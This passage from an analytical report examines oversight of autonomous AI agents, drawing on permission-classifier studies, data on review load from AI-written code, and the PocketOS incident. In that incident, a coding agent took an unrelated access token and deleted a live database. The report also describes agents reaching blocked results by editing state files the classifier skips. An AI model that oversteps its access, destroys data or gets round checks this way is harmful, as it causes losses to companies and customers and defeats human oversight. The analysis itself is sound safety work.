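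Part of the reason is that the classifier never checked 93 of the changes. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the project file that recorded the state of the system, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. In the file-deletion tasks, where this was most common, 92.9% of the unauthorised changes went through. Version control can reveal an edit afterwards, but that helps little if another program has already acted on the changed file.

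Even among the 160 changes it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It rarely blocked the deletion of a single named branch that the agent had no permission to delete, but it often blocked commands that deleted several at once. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to the breadth of a command without really checking whether the user authorised the target. On live systems it blocked more authorised and unauthorised changes. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8% there, yet auto mode still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised changes.

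| Test of the classifier | Sample | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, real use | 52 dangerous actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April, all changes | 253 changes | 81.0% | Not comparable |
| Ji and colleagues, April, checked changes only | 160 changes | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August, planted commands | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not published |

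These results are compatible, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with the 17%. The August commands were dangerous no matter who gave the order. In April, the same command could be right for one job and wrong for another, and the information needed to tell these cases apart was often in tool results that the classifier does not receive.

The versions also differ, because Anthropic has given the classifier more information since April, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code. A repeat might therefore produce fewer misses. Anthropic's documentation still lists the exemption for most edits inside the project folder. The April test was also small and artificial. It used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once. Another model judged the actions, although its judgments mostly matched a human check of 50 cases.

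The classifier's miss rate at a company will depend on which kind of danger is more common in the company's work. If half of an agent's dangerous commands resembled the August ones and half the April ones, the classifier would miss about 41% of those it checked. At a false-alarm rate of 31.9%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 permitted actions, and someone would soon be answering prompts again.

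Ji and colleagues did not test people on the ambiguous requests in their study, where a person might be most useful. Someone who asks an agent to cancel a job usually knows which job is theirs. The 1,053 testers had no such advantage, because they worked on systems that were not their own and judged commands that were dangerous on any system. Neither study measured how well developers answer a few prompts about a system they know.

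Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Companies can do this in auto mode by adding "ask" rules, which bring back the approval prompt for chosen commands such as pushing code. People would then see fewer prompts, each with more at stake. But an ask rule matches the command as written, so an agent that gets the same result by editing a file may not trigger it.

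## When code output doubles: the work of human reviewers

A company that stops asking people to approve every action still needs someone to review what the agents produce, and agents can increase that work very quickly. At one software company, monthly pull requests roughly tripled within about a year, while the number of reviewers grew by half. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to examine how it coped.

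### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company, which is mid-sized and sells software to other businesses, gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

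In the first four months of 2025, before the target, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

Some of this growth might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person first used Cursor or Claude Code, the two main coding tools. Developers started in different months, and some never appeared in the tools' logs, so the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design to subtract changes that affected everyone. They linked AI to a 1.46-fold gain for a given developer at the level of use reached in April 2026. Only about 12% of this gain came as soon as a developer adopted a tool, and the rest grew with use.

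The exact size of AI's contribution is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 45% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest were not significant at the usual 5% level. But reviewers still have to review the extra pull requests, whatever caused them.

Developers do not seem to have met the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days also explain little of the increase, as developers were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14.

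He and colleagues call the result an "upper envelope" in one version of the paper and an "upper bound" in another, which is a judgement about one favourable case, not a mathematical limit. They think most companies should expect a smaller gain, because this one was young and keen on AI, set no limit on spending for AI tools, and had plenty of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) and by a statistically insignificant 12% in those from before 2022. The label applies only to output, so a company with a smaller gain could have a worse review problem if it has fewer reviewers to spare.

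### Who or what did the reviewing

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes without human approval.

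Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives an estimate of how many pull requests received a human comment for every 100 in the original workload. The estimate is approximate because the shares and the volume may not start from exactly the same months.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
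|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many without comment as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading of good code, but it is unlikely that the code improved by just enough to keep the typical reviewer's number of commented reviews the same.

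The records include how long pull requests took, but not how long people spent reading them. After adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay does not seem to come from extra revision. Reviewers may have had too little time, or the AI-labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size does not capture.

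The total time from first commit (a saved set of code changes) to merge can give a false impression of recovery, because the company reduced it by sending fewer changes through slow human review. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took longer than about 66 hours, and this threshold fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a written human review, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume rose.

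Public code repositories show a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among what it calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents, the share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without signs of AI, so reviewers may be giving all code less attention.

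In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by agents, and agents wrote 72% of the comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers can read code without recording a review or comment, and open-source projects often have less formal review than companies, so these percentages probably overstate how much code goes unread.

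### A capacity calculation

Suppose a team receives 20 pull requests a day and each needs 30 minutes of review. That takes 10 reviewer-hours a day, and the team has 12 available. If agents double the output to 40 pull requests a day, the team needs 20 reviewer-hours but still has only 12.

The team can keep the 30-minute standard and review 24 pull requests a day, which leaves 16 more waiting each day. After four working weeks, 320 are waiting, which would take more than 13 days to clear if nothing new arrived. Or the team can review all 40 in 18 minutes each. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because reviewers under pressure may read faster.

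Adding reviewers helps only if their number grows as fast as the output. At the growth rates of the company in the study, the team would have 18 reviewer-hours a day for 62 pull requests, or about 17 minutes for each. Longer changes make the problem worse. If reading time grew in proportion to the length of the median pull request, from 35 lines to 61, the standard review would take 52 minutes, and 12 reviewer-hours would cover only about 14 pull requests.

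The company in the study added reviewers, some pull requests took longer, reviewers commented on a smaller share of them, and many changes skipped human review. Skipping human review can be reasonable. If 16 of the 40 daily changes are simple and an automatic check can test them properly, the team can give the other 24 a full review. The calculation shows only that the team has to choose among these responses, and that a target for merged pull requests does not show which ones it chose.

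### What a flat revert rate shows

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed about the same, as did its revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have undone more of the agents' code if it had often broken the product straight away.

Revert rates are much less informative about slower damage. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides undoing the change is the best response. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and code that is hard to understand may never cause a revert even though it slows everyone who works on it. Developers also often fix a fault with a new change, especially when later work depends on the faulty one.

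A flat rate can also hide growth in the number of failures, which is what customers experience. If 5% of pull requests are reverts, a company that goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 goes from 50 reverts a month to 155.

He and colleagues also found that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer's bug-fix pull requests were up 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The agents may have created more bugs, or developers may have used them to clear old ones. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-labelled pull request. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were busier in general, not just with fixes. This is reassuring, but the test could not link a fix to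 the change that caused the fault, and it missed fixes by other developers.

AI-labelled pull requests were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. The paper's revised table describes the measure as whether the pull request itself undoes an earlier change, not whether someone later reverted it. The difference may therefore only mean that people tend to undo changes themselves, rather than that AI-labelled code is better.

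The rates may have stayed steady because human review had not been catching many serious faults, so the company lost little by cutting it. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught. A company could find out by choosing some pull requests at random for a full human review and comparing their faults with those in the rest six months later.

### Code written and software released

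Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this difference among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same time would have been less reliable because many of those developers were already using AI privately.

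The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Comparing a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% gain therefore comes from the first two generations, which raised commits by about 140%, so the gap is still large.

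Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that remains after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not very easily. If both inputs matter equally at the start, the standard formula for a single stage of production is:

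output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it further. The full model has several such stages, and each one reduces the gain again.

The researchers inferred this bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not observe people reviewing code. Some of the gap may have other causes. Seventeen times as many lines may include a lot of padding, and a team can put more features into each release instead of releasing more often. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where agents may save the most work.

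Users have not shown much interest in the extra software so far. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase. A company should check whether users want the extra software before it hires more reviewers to release everything its agents write.

### How developers keep up

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. Most set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but few watched the agent while it worked. Some were very careful, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code. But each time an agent corrects something, it can change other parts of the program, so careful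 reviewers have to start again.

The interviews revealed four shortcuts that developers use to save time:

- They judge the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim summaries, file lists or the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they do not know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests is reasonable when people have written or checked them, and one developer insisted that humans must be fully responsible for the tests. Tests are a much weaker check when the same agent writes both the tests and the code, because one misunderstanding can affect both. Trusting the plan is riskier during a long run because the agent may lose track of it. One developer said that an agent starts doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes to an hour.

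The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because people use it where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. A record of this review would show that he read the whole change, but not that he lacked the knowledge to judge it. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

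The study cannot show how common these shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most were experienced programmers at companies with generous AI budgets. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which is probably why they saw little need to watch them work. The interviews, from July and August 2025, also predate the tools behind most of the growth in pull requests. Longer runs produce more to review, so the pressure to take shortcuts has probably increased, but confirming this would require interviews with people who supervise such runs.

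### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

A busy reviewer can recover with a lighter workload, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is also a lasting problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need to know the work well, understand what the agent is currently doing and stay alert. When an agent does the work, they get less practice at it and know less about what the agent is doing. They also get used to approving its output, because most of what they see is fine. This leaves them badly prepared for the rare failures, when their oversight matters most.

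Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operators practise less, but they are left with the difficult cases, which require practice. Related research describes automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. These findings come from older systems, such as aircraft controls and tools that recommend a decision. They make the argument plausible, but they do not show whether programmers lose skill by supervising agents, or how quickly.

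The direct evidence on agents is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi co-wrote both papers. Developers in those interviews felt distant from code they had not written and found it hard to make even small changes to it, but nobody tested their skills before and after. Personal accounts of boredom and fatigue have the same limitation. The low detection rate among the 1,053 people who tested Claude Code's approval prompts is not evidence of lost skill either, because most people missed the dangerous command even early in the session.

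In a user study with students, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let people finish tasks without understanding the code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI assistance scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Those who delegated all the coding did worst. These results show that people learn less about code they did not write, but finding out whether experts forget what they already know would take a study of the same people over months or years.

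A company can lose the skill even if its current experts keep theirs, because experts retire or leave. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, warns that companies which hire no junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. It cites payroll data showing that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. AI is only one possible cause of the decline, but the warning applies to any company that stops training beginners.

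Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries over agents that expose their mistakes. So far, this is a prediction based on how such training works.

This whole argument would be weaker if people adapted to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they will, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge while an agent acts, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their answer is only partly convincing, since Anthropic's usage data showed experienced users approving less but interrupting more. That looks like some adaptation, although the data do not show that users interrupted at the right moments.

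Others expect better tools to solve the problem, for example by explaining what an agent did and why. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation closely and that the explanation may be wrong. A third objection is that well-aligned agents (agents that reliably do what people intend) will need no supervision. Nobody has built such agents yet, so a company cannot plan on having them. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is weaker when applied to external checks, because a test suite does not get tired or lose practice, though people still need enough skill to decide what it should test.

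### Ways to protect human judgement

Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose make a person think at the right moment. For example, a reviewer might write down the expected solution before seeing the agent's, or have to verify something specific before an agent takes a risky step. The others, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, protect skill and attention over time. Much of the support for these remedies comes from research on other kinds of automation, and some are new ideas that nobody has tested with agents. They also take time, and Monks has itself debated whether to slow its staff down.

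Planting known errors in the agents' work is one of the more useful proposals because it measures what reviewers catch. In the capacity example, one planted error a day would use half an hour of the team's 12 hours. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a manager should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions, especially about individuals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that companies may use the data for other purposes. The planted errors must never reach the live product.

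Incentives may matter more than any of these exercises. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume, and separating the job of reviewing from the benefit of getting a change approved. The company with the doubling target did the opposite by counting merged pull requests, since a careful reviewer who holds up a bad change lowers that number. He and colleagues suggest that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The team with 12 reviewer-hours would then choose its 16 unreviewed changes deliberately. It could skip changes that are well tested and easy to reverse in version control, and spend the full half hour on anything that touches payments or customer data.

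## The PocketOS deletion: an agent with access it did not need

Version control does not usually cover a company's stored data. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS lost access to its recent backups at the same time. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

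### From a test task to the live database

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote while the data was still missing. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

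To do that, the agent looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave full access to the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

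Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, even though the payment system was still billing them.

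Railway recovered the data on Sunday, "apparently in full" according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). PocketOS had been without it for about two days. Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane writes that Cooper had replied to his early messages, but neither of them explains why the recovery started so late.

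### Controls for each step

| What happened | Control that could have helped | Does it work with nobody watching? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix | An approval prompt before risky commands | No, a person has to judge the command |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Tokens that expire quickly and that the agent cannot read | Yes |
| The token allowed deletion | A token that can only change domains | Yes |
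| A test task affected live data | Separate accounts and credentials for test and live systems | Yes |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A second confirmation that the agent cannot give | Yes, the data stays until a person confirms |
| | A delay before the deletion becomes final | Only if someone notices in time |
| PocketOS lost its recent backups | A copy in an account that the agent cannot access | Yes, if the copying still works |

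Narrow tokens follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs. The agent was working on the test system, so it needed no access to live storage. Short-lived tokens also help. If the domain token had expired an hour after someone last changed a domain, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

Under these limits, an agent that lacks the access to fix a login problem may stop in the middle of the night and wait for someone to arrive. That delay is reasonable when the alternative is an agent that can delete live data, but it explains why people leave tokens with broad access in convenient places.

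Crane wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose a delay instead. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested by other software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to those requests. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on Railway's help forum, also confirms the change. A delay suits automated work better, because a script that cleans up old test storage can keep running without a person. It would also have been enough to save the data at PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes.

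A 48-hour delay leaves little margin for the longest agent runs. If an agent deletes something in the first hour of a two-day run and nobody looks until the end, at most an hour remains to undo it. If the run is slightly longer or a holiday weekend delays the check, the data is gone. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest time nobody is watching, or the provider should alert a person as soon as software schedules a deletion.

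An independent backup is the last protection and the only one in the table that also helps after a hardware failure or a malicious attack. It has to be out of the agent's reach, since a copy is nearly useless if the same token can delete both it and the database. It also has to be recent. PocketOS had a backup it could restore, but three months of bookings were missing from it.

### What PocketOS and Railway disagree about

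Crane and Railway agree on the order of events but disagree about the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by action, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

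Crane seems to be wrong about environments but largely right about actions. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. The only finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that a customer logs into with a Railway account. A token for changing a live service's domains has to work in the live environment, so even a token limited to that environment could presumably have deleted the live volume. PocketOS could have reduced the risk by choosing a narrower token or keeping it somewhere else, but Railway may not have offered the exact protection it needed.

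Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab answers that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Both descriptions can be accurate, because PocketOS could not see or restore a recent backup but Railway's staff could. When only the provider can reach a copy, the customer's recovery time depends on how fast the provider responds.

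Railway also calls the route the agent used "legacy", which suggests it had been forgotten. But Abdelwahab writes that automated deployment scripts have always relied on valid requests taking effect at once, as this one did. It would be fairer to say that Railway built its protections for people using the dashboard and had not yet extended them to requests from software.

Cursor's account is missing from the public record. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and ABC News had asked both for comment. The biggest gap in the record is which approval setting PocketOS used. A thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all, of its internal workings*, lists three settings: running commands automatically in an isolated environment, asking every time, and running everything without asking, which Cursor advises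 against. According to Cursor's June documentation, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), terminal commands need approval by default, but agents can read files without it.

How the blame is shared depends on which setting Cursor was using. If it asked for approval every time, somebody at PocketOS probably approved the deletion, just as most people approved the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. If it ran everything without asking, PocketOS had given up that protection. If it used the isolated environment, the isolation did not keep the agent away from the live system, and Cursor bears more of the blame. Crane says that PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project configuration, but he doesn't mention the setting or any approval prompt.

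### Was it only a failure of enforcement?

Crane mainly concludes that written rules for an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", so the services it connects to must block dangerous actions themselves. He blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Railway accepts some of this criticism but also blames the agent, which Cooper called a "rogue customer AI". Others blamed Crane. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes the criticism he received, and one reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume.

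Better enforcement would have prevented most of the damage, but the agent also went well beyond its task. It treated deletion as a repair for a login problem, took a credential that nobody had given it for this work, and assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. A careful engineer would have asked before doing any of this. If the token had worked only in the test environment, the agent might still have deleted a volume without permission, but PocketOS would have lost a test copy instead of its business records.

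Permissions also cannot prevent an agent from making bad decisions with the access it does need. An agent that updates customer records has to be able to change them, so it can change the wrong ones even with a correctly scoped token. So the deletion was a failure of judgement as well as enforcement. Enforcement is still the better place to start, because a company can test whether a token can delete a volume but cannot test every situation in which a model might decide to delete one.

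The evidence about the agent's reasoning is weaker than Crane suggests. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable. A language model asked to explain a disaster will readily produce a plausible apology, whether or not it describes what led to the action. A full log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the deletion request.

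The confession does show a problem with the written rules. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's intent but not its wording. People who write such rules have to foresee the kinds of damage an agent might do, and the author of this one was apparently thinking of lost code. A broader rule against guessing covered the deletion but did not prevent it.

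A better model might make such decisions less often, but upgrading is not a safe substitute for access limits. Crane had chosen what he considered the most capable model for sale. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported a similar case in which the newer Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. A permission classifier could also have stopped the deletion, but Cursor's guidance for a mode that uses one, *Auto-review Run Mode*, tells users to treat it as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

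Railway's missing delay was probably the most important single failure. Railway had already built the protection, which would have covered every customer without relying on good judgement from the agent or PocketOS. PocketOS was responsible for leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach and for going three months without a backup it could restore by itself. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected". This was an understandable mistake for a small company that depends on a hosting provider, but a practice recovery would have exposed it.

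### Why a final review comes too late

Reviewing finished work protects a company only if rejecting the work restores the earlier state. Rejecting an unmerged pull request does that, but it can't bring back a deleted database. If the PocketOS agent had then fixed its login problem, a reviewer might have seen a sensible code change with no sign of the deletion, which happened outside the code. Even a reviewer who noticed the deletion could not have reversed it by rejecting the change.

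As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and one action in 100,000 permanently destroys something. About 1% of runs then include such an action, and a company with 200 runs a year has an 86% chance of at least one. A perfect review at the end of every run would not change that figure. A control that stops nine in ten of these actions before they take effect would reduce it to about 18%.

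The risk grows the longer an agent runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had not covered, then restored limited access while monitoring whole sequences of actions. At PocketOS, reading a file or contacting the hosting provider would have looked ordinary by itself, but the combination was suspicious because an agent with a test task was using a token from an unrelated file to delete storage. To prevent the deletion, a monitor would have had to hold the last request until a person or another system had checked it. An alarm afterwards would have helped little, since Crane found out what had happened within ten minutes anyway.

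Companies can check most of these protections before a run starts. They can list every credential on the machine the agent will use and test whether each one can delete a dummy volume. Then they can time a restore of the latest backup into an empty system. The same checks make sense wherever an agent can reach the only copy of something valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of editing.

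## From coding to other departments: Monks and Garner Health

Companies are starting to use agents in sales, customer support and marketing. In these departments, agents need access to valuable records, often write to people outside the company, and rarely have a test suite to check their work. Monks, a marketing company, already runs coding agents unattended for long periods and wants to do the same in social media and advertising. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given every employee a coding agent connected to the systems they work in.

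### How many companies are scaling agents

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for the consulting firm McKinsey (*The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. With 595 respondents from large organisations, the 13-point rise is probably not due to chance, but respondents were describing their own employers and nobody audited their answers.

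An organisation counts toward the 40% even if it uses agents widely in only one department. The shares for single departments are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's figures for respondents at organisations of all sizes: 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management (organising and finding a company's own information), 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey defined an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. That includes agents that work for only two minutes, so the survey doesn't show how many companies let agents run for days.

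### Monks: long runs without an error count

Monks belongs to S4 Capital, a London-listed advertising group. Most of Monks' long agent runs produce the company's own software. According to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, staff write the requirements before a run starts. Several agents then divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review each other's work. Until a few months ago, developers had to write detailed instructions for dividing tasks and passing work between agents. Wesley ter Haar, Monks' chief AI and revenue officer, says current models do this themselves.

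Ter Haar also described agents "working for 36 to 48 hours and not making mistakes". He gave no number of runs, no definition of a mistake and no count of faults found later. If one run in four contained a mistake, ten runs in a row would still be clean about 6% of the time. The Bun port had a large test suite, which still missed at least 19 regressions. The agents at Monks probably made mistakes that nobody there noticed. Agents reviewing each other's work adds limited assurance, since the self-critique experiments showed that a reviewer can share the author's errors.

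S4 also has a commercial interest in the claim. Digiday's *‘The billable hour does not allow for any meaningful innovation’* reports that the company expects about a quarter of Monks' revenue to come from subscriptions that bundle agents with senior staff by the end of the year. On S4's August earnings call, ter Haar said the biggest surprise in AI this year was how long it could work unsupervised. MarketBeat's *S4 Capital H1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions longer unsupervised workflows and better retention of context, but no error rate. Like-for-like net revenue had just fallen 4.7%, so S4 had good reason to show investors a cheaper way of working.

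### Can engagement data replace a test suite?

Monks is now adapting its system for social media and for performance marketing, which is advertising judged by measurable responses such as clicks or purchases. The agents act when they detect an event, such as a new trend, a run of comments or a post that starts to do badly. According to MarketBeat's summary, it takes 15 minutes to an hour to go from spotting an opportunity to producing a finished piece. The agents would run for days but work in short bursts, without a person writing new requirements before each one. Instead, staff have to write standing rules that fit events nobody has seen yet.

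Ter Haar expects that these agents can check their work against engagement data, such as likes, comments and shares, as coding agents check theirs against requirements. The whole plan depends on this assumption, which is only partly right. Engagement is an external check, but it measures only whether people reacted, while a client's requirements also cover accuracy, tone, law and company policy.

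Suppose a client sells skin cream and forbids medical claims that its lawyers have not approved. An agent publishes two posts, each seen by 50,000 people. The first promises softer skin, and 2% of viewers react. The second promises to cure eczema, and 4% react. Some of those 2,000 reactions may even be complaints from doctors, which also count as engagement. The agent concludes that the second post was twice as good and learns to write more like it. It gets no sign that the claim that attracted people also broke the client's policy.

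The client could avoid this by using a policy check to decide whether a post may appear at all, and engagement only to rank the posts that pass. If a single score combined both, enough engagement could outweigh a breach. Software can look for forbidden words, but an agent can imply a cure without using any of them, so a person or a separate evaluator would have to judge the harder cases.

That check has to come before publication. Developers can test code before anyone uses it, but engagement data arrive only after the public has seen the post. By then people may have taken screenshots, which remain even if the company deletes the post.

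The data are also noisy. In the skin cream example, about 1,100 views of each post would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate. To detect an improvement from 2.0% to 2.2%, the agent would need about 80,000 views of each post (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). An agent that reacts whenever a post does badly will often be reacting to chance. Its changes may seem to work because an unusually bad hour tends to be followed by a more normal one anyway. Monks could test whether the changes help by having the agents leave a random half of the weak posts alone.

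Engagement may also have little to do with sales, which are usually what the client wants. An unnamed executive in Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* (2026) points out that too many outside influences affect a purchase for an agency to take full credit. Someone may buy a car because they liked one they rode in. Performance marketing is a better place to start than general social media work, because an advertiser can show an ad to a random part of the audience and compare purchases. Damage to a brand's reputation can't be tested as quickly.

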